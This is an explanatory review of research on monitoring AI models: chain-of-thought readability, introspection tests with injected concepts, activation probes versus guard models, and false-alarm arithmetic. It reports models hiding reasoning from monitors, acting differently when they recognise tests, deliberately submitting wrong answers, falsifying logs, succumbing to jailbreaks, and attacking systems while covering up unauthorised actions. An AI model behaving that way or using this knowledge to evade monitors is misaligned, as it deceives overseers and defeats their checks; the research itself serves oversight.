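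A few days later, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that the company's ability to rely on monitoring the chain of thought is "progressively diminishing". Pachocki gives three reasons. First, models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise the tool use and messages, which makes it harder to keep training from shaping the reasoning itself. Second, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Third, they can do much more than before without writing any reasoning at all.

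In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports the last of these trends in Anthropic's own models, with Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already used verbalizers to find signs that Claude sometimes treats a situation as a test without saying so in writing.

It is hard to know why a topic disappears from a model's written reasoning. In a test that tempts models to falsify logs, OpenAI's o3 reasoned about oversight or grading in 54.9% of samples towards the end of its capability training, but the released version did so in only 2.7%. Its rate of misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had learned not to write such thoughts down.

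### Tasks too long for a single pass

The best argument that chains of thought remain informative is based on the structure of the models. Korbak (2025) argues in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks. Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps, each of which needs the previous result, and there is no shortcut. The model has 100 layers and can do one step per layer. Attention carries information between positions in the text, but only from lower layers to higher ones. After 100 steps the result is at the top layer, and the model can only get it back to the bottom layer by writing a token. The model therefore has to write down intermediate results at least nine times before it can finish.

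For this kind of task, at least some of the tokens must contain information about the problem. A row of dots gives the model more positions to compute at in parallel, but the dots are the same whatever the model computes, so they can't carry a result back to the first layer.

The argument doesn't guarantee that the information will be in plain English, since a private code would work just as well. It also applies only to the parts of a task that need many steps. A model might write out a long calculation but never mention what the result is for, because deciding to deceive someone may take only a few steps. Korbak also relied on evidence that models have difficulty keeping information out of their reasoning even when told to, and the Astra results weaken that point.

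Still, models' written reasoning is often revealing. The Decoder describes a model that listed all ten correct answers to a test question in its reasoning, then submitted only five and changed two of them to wrong ones. Someone who saw only the submission would have thought the model didn't know the answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, from December 2025, found that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several leading AI companies and other organisations, calls the method promising but imperfect.

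OpenAI thinks Astra's ability to evade monitoring may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, as Korbak's argument would predict. But the number of such tasks grows as models learn to do more in a single pass, so a later model may not need to write out its reasoning for a task where an earlier model did.

### Noticing an injected concept

A researcher can also ask a model directly about its internal state. The difficulty is that its training data is full of people describing their thoughts, so it can produce a convincing description without examining anything. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for a genuine case of introspection:

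- The report is accurate.
- It depends causally on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different report.
- This influence is internal. A model that infers its state by reading its own earlier output doesn't qualify.
- The model represents the fact that it is in this state before reporting it. If a researcher stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", the sentence "I am thinking about love" may show only that tendency.

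To test for this, Lindsey used steering to inject known concepts into a model's activations. For example, he added a vector for text in capital letters while asking Claude Opus 4.1 whether it noticed an injected thought. The model said it did and that the thought seemed to be about loudness or shouting. It reported the injection before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that their false-alarm rate was roughly zero.

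In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation where the word made no sense. Asked about it, the model said the word was an accident. But if he also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activations, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended on an earlier internal state as well as on the text. The experiment also shows that such a report can be false, because the model had not chosen the word in either case.

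Lindsey stresses that the models still usually fail, that injection is unlike anything a model normally encounters, and that he has no direct evidence for the fourth condition. The models also added details that nobody can verify, such as that the thought felt "overly intense".

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that noticing an injection and knowing what was injected are separate abilities. They repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in up to 53.9% of coherent responses but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

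When Qwen named the wrong concept, it seems to have fallen back on a default word. Of the 4,733 wrong concepts it named, 74.8% were "apple", and Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked simply to "Name a word". If the model had partial access to the injected concept, its mistakes should have resembled that concept, such as "boat" for "ship".

The correct answers may not show access to the content either. Adding a vector for "bread" makes a model more likely to write "bread" whatever the question, so the model could detect that something is odd and start to name a concept, and the vector could then push it towards the right word. Two further experiments support this explanation. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the model began its reply, it named the concept much less often, while detection was less affected. When they placed the concept word in the model's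 earlier reply as a clue, correct naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4.

Tests of whether a model can detect an injection need careful controls, because injection can also make the model answer yes to other strange questions. At one of the better settings, Qwen answered yes 29% of the time when asked if it felt that it had hands, and 16.3% of the time when asked if Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it agreed to either of these, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't explain the whole effect. At many other layers, though, Qwen was just as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself, so its reports about itself at those layers are poor evidence of introspection.

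*Latent Introspection* (2026) gives some evidence that models retain information about the content of an injected concept. Researchers injected a concept during the first part of a conversation and stopped before asking about it, so the written conversation was the same with or without the injection. Under some prompts, the model's responses and later activations still carried information about which concept had been injected. The researchers accept that this could come from two separate processes, one that detects an anomaly and another in which traces of the concept persist. Lederman and Mahowald object that a concept can become more probable without the model recognising it as an injected thought.

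*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* supports the separation between detection and naming, because it found that different circuits in different layers handle them. It also cites work by Rivera and Africa, who trained models to detect up to 95.5% of injections and name 71.2% of concepts that they had not seen in training. Training can therefore improve both abilities a great deal, but success with artificial injections doesn't show that a model would report a naturally occurring goal or suspicion equally well. Until someone tests that, researchers should treat a report such as "something is unusual, and it is about apples" as two claims, the first of which is much better supported.

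### Does a model assert anything?

Philosophers also disagree about whether a model's sentences are assertions. On one account, to assert something is to present it as what one believes, so a system without beliefs cannot assert anything. Williams and colleagues say philosophy could help to answer whether leading models have the mental states that lying requires.

Other philosophers understand assertion as a commitment. A person who asserts that the tests passed has to defend the claim if someone challenges it, withdraw it if it turns out false, and accept blame for misleading others. A chatbot can do the first two without having beliefs in any rich sense. It can't be punished or lose a reputation as a person can, so a sceptic may conclude that only the company behind it can take on the commitment.

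Written reasoning is a harder case on both accounts, because the model usually isn't addressing anyone. It resembles notes on scrap paper, where a person may write down a claim just to see what follows from it. A false sentence in such reasoning is not normally a lie, although it might be one if the model wrote it to mislead a monitor.

The answer affects whether a false report is a lie or only an error, but a report can be useful evidence either way. People can rely on a thermometer, which asserts nothing, because its reading depends on the temperature. Researchers have to establish a similar dependence between a model's self-reports and each kind of state they want to know about.

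## How much can safety monitoring rely on these readings?

How reliable a reading has to be depends on what people do with it. A company that uses activations to choose which conversations its staff should look at can tolerate many mistakes. But a single mistake may matter a great deal if the company uses them to declare a model safe, and nobody may notice it.

### Three uses of a reading

A harm classifier predicts from activations whether a conversation or an action is harmful. It is useful if its score correlates with harm on the inputs it will receive, whatever the underlying direction represents. A bank's fraud filter may similarly rely on the time of a purchase, although three in the morning doesn't mean "fraud". The developer needs only tested reliability under stated conditions, which should include the languages, conversation lengths, tools and model version. If the direction represented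 the same thing in every context, the developer would have a reason to expect the classifier to work outside those conditions. Without that reason, each extension needs a new test, because a reading can fail under new conditions, as when factuality scores reversed in long conversations.

An investigator can use readings as hypotheses to check by other means, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did when they followed up a verbalizer's descriptions with independent methods. Readings can be useful for this even if most of them are wrong. If one hypothesis in ten is right and each takes an hour to check, the investigator finds a real problem about every ten hours. The readings don't need stable content either, because they only have to suggest tests whose results don't depend on the readings being true. But if the readings contain nothing suspicious, the investigator can't conclude that there is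 no problem.

The claim that a model has no harmful aim is much harder to support, because it covers situations that nobody has tested. The tool would have to detect the aim in any form it might take. A low score would have to mean the same thing in every situation, or change in meaning according to a rule the developer knows.

### Detecting harmful text

Developers often screen conversations with guard models, which are separate language models trained to read a text and write a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a detector called SIREN that instead reads an ordinary model's activations. They trained a linear probe on each layer, with a penalty that pushed most of its weights towards zero, and kept the neurons with the largest remaining weights. A small network then combined these neurons' activations, with more weight on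 the layers whose probes had worked best.

Macro-F1 averages a detector's F1 scores for harmful and harmless texts. The score for harmful texts is high only if the detector finds most of them and most of the texts it flags are harmful. On seven benchmarks, SIREN averaged a macro-F1 of 86.7 out of 100 when it read the activations of Qwen3-4B, and a guard model fine-tuned from the same model averaged 83.4. With the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, SIREN averaged 85.7 and the corresponding guard model averaged 70.7.

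These comparisons favour SIREN because it was trained on other examples from the same seven benchmarks, while Jiao and colleagues used the guard models as released. A better test used reasoning traces from three models, a kind of text SIREN had never been trained on. SIREN still beat the guard models, by an average of 11.2% for the 8-billion-parameter versions, so its advantage doesn't come only from familiarity with the benchmarks.

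### Detecting harmful actions

An agent can do harm without writing anything that looks harmful. Suppose a user asks an agent to review an invoice, and the agent pays it. Even if the supplier and amount are correct, the payment is unsafe because the user never authorised it. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety From Within*, studied how well guard models detect this kind of unsafe tool use.

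Jiao and Anderson compared pairs of records in which the messages and the agent's final action were identical. In the unsafe record, the description of the tool that the agent called was missing information. The verdicts of three guard models ranked these pairs no better than chance. Yet the unsafe record scored higher along a direction in the guard models' own activations in up to 94% of pairs, and in up to 98% for general-purpose models. When they removed the same information from a tool that the agent never used, the direction did no better than chance, so it was responding to more than a shortened description.

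A second direction, for openly harmful content, was almost at right angles to the one for unsafe tool use. Angles between directions can mislead, but Jiao and Anderson also found that each direction ranked the other kind of pair less accurately. A label like "unsafe" therefore covers at least two signals, and a classifier that has learned one may miss the other.

They then built a detector called TACIT, which can use both signals. They trained it on six benchmarks of agent behaviour, then retrained it six times, leaving out one benchmark each time. The table gives the macro-F1 of the best version on Qwen3-4B.

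| Benchmark | Training included it | Training left it out |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 97.0 | 89.4 |
| ASSEBench | 89.8 | 84.3 |
| ATBench | 94.5 | 58.7 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 72.7 | 57.3 |
| AgentDojo | 76.9 | 56.2 |
| TraceSafe | 86.5 | 48.3 |
| Average | 86.2 | 65.7 |
| Best guard model, average | 62.3 | 61.1 |

A developer who saw only the middle column would greatly overestimate how well the detector works on a new kind of task. On Llama 3.1 8B, the simplest version of TACIT averaged 58.3 on benchmarks left out of its training, which is worse than the best guard model. Some of the drop may occur because the benchmarks label content under different policies on what counts as unsafe, but a company that deploys a detector in a new setting will have the same problem.

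TACIT also illustrates how little a classifier has to assume about content. It reads the activations of a small open model as that model processes a record of what an agent did. The records in OpenAgentSafety come from other companies' agents, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, whose activations Jiao and Anderson couldn't see. A high score therefore can't be a direct reading of what the agent believed or intended, but it can still help predict whether the agent did something unsafe.

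### What activations add to other methods

A safety monitor can read a model's text instead of its activations. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) compared the two approaches on responses from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Their four probes read one layer of that model and differed in how they combined the scores of individual tokens. The two text monitors were a smaller Qwen model that they fine-tuned on the same kind of data as the probes, and Qwen3Guard, a released guard model. They set each threshold to give 1% false alarms on a calibration set, then measured performance on the test responses.

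| Monitor | AUROC | Harmful responses caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over tokens | 0.982 | 89.6% | 3.9% |
| Probe, last token | 0.972 | 73.7% | 2.5% |
| Probe, rolling score | 0.971 | 92.8% | 6.8% |
| Probe, attention-weighted | 0.965 | 85.5% | 3.9% |
| Fine-tuned text monitor | 0.995 | 92.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 95.1% | 2.1% |

The text monitors were more accurate, and all four probes gave at least two and a half times as many false alarms as intended. The probes' main advantage is that they need little extra computation, since the model has to compute its activations anyway. They were also competitive at raising an alarm while the model was still writing. In that test, the rolling probe caught 91.3% of harmful responses, half of them within the first 14% of the text, and gave false alarms on 1.7% of safe responses. Qwen3Guard caught 94.8%, usually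 sooner, but gave false alarms on 5.8%.

Much of the apparent conflict between these results and those of SIREN and TACIT comes from which models the methods were compared with. TACIT's large lead was over guard models that had not trained on its data. When Jiao and Anderson fully fine-tuned the same two models on TACIT's training data, the best version of TACIT was 2 points ahead on one and less than half a point behind on the other. SIREN and the best version of TACIT also combined several layers, while Guan and colleagues' probes read only one. With equal training data, neither approach has a large and consistent advantage in accuracy.

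Guan and colleagues also compared direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer some answers to others, with three kinds of steering as ways of preventing harmful answers. Averaged over three models, one well-known jailbreak prompt succeeded 41.1% of the time before any intervention and 2.7% after DPO. The best steering method reduced the rate only to 30.8%. But after the researchers fine-tuned the DPO models on harmless instructions, the rate went back up to 43.6%.

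A probe could make up for much of this loss. After the harmless fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded against the 14-billion-parameter DPO model 50.0% of the time on average. Blocking the responses that a probe flagged reduced that rate to 4.2% but slightly increased refusals of harmless requests. On this evidence, a probe is most useful as a low-compute second safeguard alongside ordinary safety training.

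### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

If sparse autoencoder features corresponded to a model's own concepts, a classifier built from a few of them should be less likely than an ordinary probe to learn accidental patterns in its training data, and so should work better on new kinds of input. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this prediction in 2025, using prompts in which a user asks for help with something harmful.

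Researchers trained classifiers to detect harmful requests from Gemma 2 9B's activations on 4,046 prompts, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets. Some of the new prompts hid a harmful request inside an unfamiliar jailbreak. Others looked harmful but weren't, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous instruction. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect on the new prompts, with an AUROC of 0.999. Classifiers that used a single sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature couldn't fit the training data. Those that used about 20 features could, but they did worse than the linear probe on the new prompts, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

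The SAEs did help find a fault in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless prompts included questions. Smith and colleagues removed such differences before the final comparison, so the SAEs contributed to the linear probe's success. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also from 2025, reports that simpler methods found such faults about as well, and that adding SAEs to a set of other classifiers did not consistently improve results.

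Smith and colleagues don't know why the linear probe performed better. The model may have no simple concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe's direction is a mixture of many others. Or it may have one that the SAEs failed to learn. Someone using a classifier doesn't need to know which explanation is right, as long as their prompts resemble the ones tested. The tests used single prompts and included only two new jailbreaks and two new harmless tasks, so the result doesn't extend to long conversations or to agents.

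### Judging interpretability by practical tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed its approach partly because of this result. In December 2025, the team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommended that researchers judge their methods by proxy tasks, which have a measurable result and stand in for the real aim. One such task is uncovering a goal that other researchers have trained into a model. The team had spent much of 2024 making SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features. It came to think that it had learned little from this measure about what SAEs were good for, and far more from tasks like detecting harmful intent.

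The team's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model never misbehaved on the existing alignment tests, apparently because it was good at recognising them. When the researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from its activations, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. They had found the direction by comparing one pair of prompts, and using SAEs worked no better.

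This example shows that a method can be useful before anyone understands why it works. The 8% figure is a good reason to distrust the original 0%. But treating 8% as the rate at which the model would misbehave in real use requires assuming that the direction represents awareness of being tested and that removing it changed nothing else. The DeepMind team acknowledges that ruling out side effects is one of the main difficulties with experiments like this.

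Researchers can also become too good at a proxy task. One of the team's examples is a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could do very well on a benchmark and still miss a model that lies without admitting it.

In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader raises a more basic objection, arguing that demanding practical results steers people away from the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance how their theories would change the world. Another replies that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Practical tests are clearly the right standard for classifiers and sources of hypotheses, because these only need to be useful. The objection is stronger for the claim that a model has no harmful aim. Researchers can check whether a method finds a goal they planted,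 but they have no model known to lack harmful aims in every situation, so they can't test whether a method certifies such models correctly.

### Ninety-nine catches among ten thousand alerts

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose a company monitors one million transcripts, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor detects 99% of harmful transcripts and gives false alarms on 1% of the rest:

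catches = 0.99 × 100 = 99

false alarms = 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

The company gets 10,098 alerts, and about one in 102 is real. Suppose the false-alarm rate doubles to 2% because the model is working in an unfamiliar context, such as a new language or new tools. The table shows the result if this affects all the transcripts, and if it affects only a tenth of them.

| False-alarm rate | Catches | False alarms | Real alerts |
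|---|---|---|---|
| 1% everywhere | 99 | 9,999 | 1 in 102 |
| 2% everywhere | 99 | 19,998 | 1 in 203 |
| 2% in a tenth of transcripts, 1% elsewhere | 99 | 10,999 | 1 in 112 |

If all the transcripts are affected, the company needs twice as many reviewers to catch the same 99 cases. If only a tenth are affected, the total number of alerts rises by about 10%, which the company could easily mistake for ordinary variation. It would find the problem only if it counted alerts separately for each context.

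A fall in the detection rate is even harder to notice. Suppose half of the harmful transcripts come from the unfamiliar context, and the monitor detects only 50% of them there. The monitor then catches about 75 harmful transcripts instead of 99, but the total number of alerts falls only from 10,098 to about 10,074. Reviewers see only the transcripts that the monitor flags, so they don't see the harmful ones it misses.

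A small difference in AUROC can mean a large difference in the work of reviewing alerts. In Guan and colleagues' comparison, the rolling probe and the fine-tuned text monitor had AUROCs of 0.971 and 0.995 and caught the same share of harmful responses. But the probe's false-alarm rate was 6.8% and the text monitor's was 0.2%, so on the million transcripts the probe would raise about 68,000 false alarms and the text monitor about 2,000. About one in 734 of the probe's alerts would be real, compared with one in 23 of the text monitor's.

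A company can reduce the burden by checking alerts a second time with a slower method. If the second monitor also had a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, and its mistakes were independent of the first monitor's, it would pass on 98 real cases and about 100 false alarms. Reviewers could easily read that many transcripts. But two monitors trained on the same labels will probably share some mistakes. For example, both might flag a warning about a scam as a scam. Combining a monitor that reads activations with one that reads text may help if they make mistakes on different transcripts, which the company would have to measure.

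### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on explaining completely how models work, by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. Lindsey writes that over the past year the team has shifted towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because a complete explanation has proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text is turning out to be feasible.

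Another reason is that the company has more urgent questions to answer. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. After such an incident, investigators want to know what the model was thinking when it acted and what in the context influenced its decision. Internal readings can suggest answers, which investigators can often test by changing the context and rerunning the model.

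Anthropic also runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. The team is interested in misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words. Guan and colleagues instead compared how well activation monitors and text monitors recognised harmful responses, where both could use the evidence in the text. Activation monitors have a stronger case when the text reveals nothing, because a text monitor can't detect the behaviour. But researchers also have the fewest examples with known answers for these cases, so nobody can yet give a trustworthy detection rate.

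Lindsey says that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The high rate of false claims in verbalizers' descriptions is one reason to agree. Such mistakes do limited damage when the monitor is an extra layer, because a false alarm only takes some time to review and other safeguards may still stop harm that the monitor misses. If the monitor were the main defence, the company would treat the absence of an alarm as evidence of safety, so it would need to know how often the monitor fails to raise an alarm when something is wrong.

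### Ruling out a harmful aim

Testing can't establish that a model would behave well everywhere. OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* that nobody can put a model in every possible environment, so it relies on proxies: fixed sets of tests, observations of how models behave in training and deployment, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour.

OpenAI also compared how models behave in tests and in production. Models that often reasoned about being tested were more likely to respect warnings in production than in similar test cases, although one might expect them to behave better when they suspect a test. Still, models that did better in tests tended to do better in production. Tests can therefore help a company choose between models even when their failure rates don't match those in real use.

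Simple statistics also limit what good results can prove. If a model misbehaves in a share p of situations, the chance that it passes n randomly chosen tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A model with a failure rate of one in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row. So if a model passes all 3,000, a developer can be fairly confident that its failure rate is below one in 1,000. A rate just below that would still mean hundreds of failures in a million conversations. The calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the situations the model will encounter, and rare and unfamiliar situations are the hardest to sample.

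Activations could add to this evidence by revealing a harmful aim that hasn't yet affected the model's behaviour. But to judge a negative reading, the developer needs to know how often the method detects such aims when they exist. Researchers created most of the available examples, and deception probes did much worse on models trained to keep a secret than on models told to lie.

A developer could instead make the narrower claim that the model behaved well in a stated set of situations, and that probes with known detection rates for certain kinds of deception found none. For this claim, the probes need only tested reliability, as a harm classifier does. The claim would support a decision to use the model in similar situations, but it wouldn't show that the model has no harmful aim.

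### Can monitors keep up with new contexts?

Some critics think that safety research has no good way of dealing with context at all. They argue that interpretability results depend too closely on a particular model, architecture and set of tools. More abstract theories of intelligent agents take too little account of context, so they apply to any system, but researchers need to do a lot of work to derive a prediction about a real one. The critics attribute both problems to a reliance on formal definitions. Concepts like deception and harm are easy to illustrate but hard to define, because their instances resemble one another in overlapping ways without all sharing a single feature.

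On this view, interpretability research relies on two assumptions. The first is that the internal structures it studies will stay much the same as AI systems become more capable, and the second is that those structures will continue to predict what the systems do. The first could fail if developers adopted a new architecture. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, is a mild example, because researchers had to adapt their transformer tools to use them on it. The second could fail even if the model stayed the same. For example, a company might have a good probe for a model's plans and then give the model a notebook. If the model writes its plans there and reads back one step at a time, the whole plan may never appear in any activation that the probe reads.

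In practice, a company can retest its monitors and retrain them whenever something changes. Retraining often takes little time. Jiao and Anderson trained their probe in 0.36 hours, compared with 2.11 hours for fully fine-tuning the model. Retraining can also greatly improve a monitor's performance. The simplest version of TACIT on Qwen3-4B had a macro-F1 of 41.7 on TraceSafe when trained without examples from that benchmark and 77.5 when trained with them. For the notebook, a company could train a monitor that reads the file together with the activations.

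Retesting the monitor works well for changes the company knows about, such as a new model or a new tool, because it can schedule a test before release. Other changes happen during use. A user may draw a model into an unusual role over a hundred messages, and nobody at the company will know that the monitor needs retesting. The company could look for conversations that differ from those in its tests and send a sample to human reviewers, but it would need a measure of difference that detects the changes that matter.

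Retraining also requires labelled examples of harm in the new context. TACIT's developers had thousands of labelled records, but a company whose agents have just started a new kind of work may have no examples of serious harm, and it doesn't want to wait for harm to occur. It can write artificial examples, but Devbunova's probe for evaluation awareness shows that a classifier can easily learn the layout of its examples instead of the property they were meant to illustrate.

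The critics are therefore right that retraining doesn't provide a general theory of context, but a harm classifier doesn't need one if the company can keep its tests up to date. When the company can't test a new context in time, it can limit what the model may do there, for example by requiring a person to approve payments or deletions until there are enough test results.
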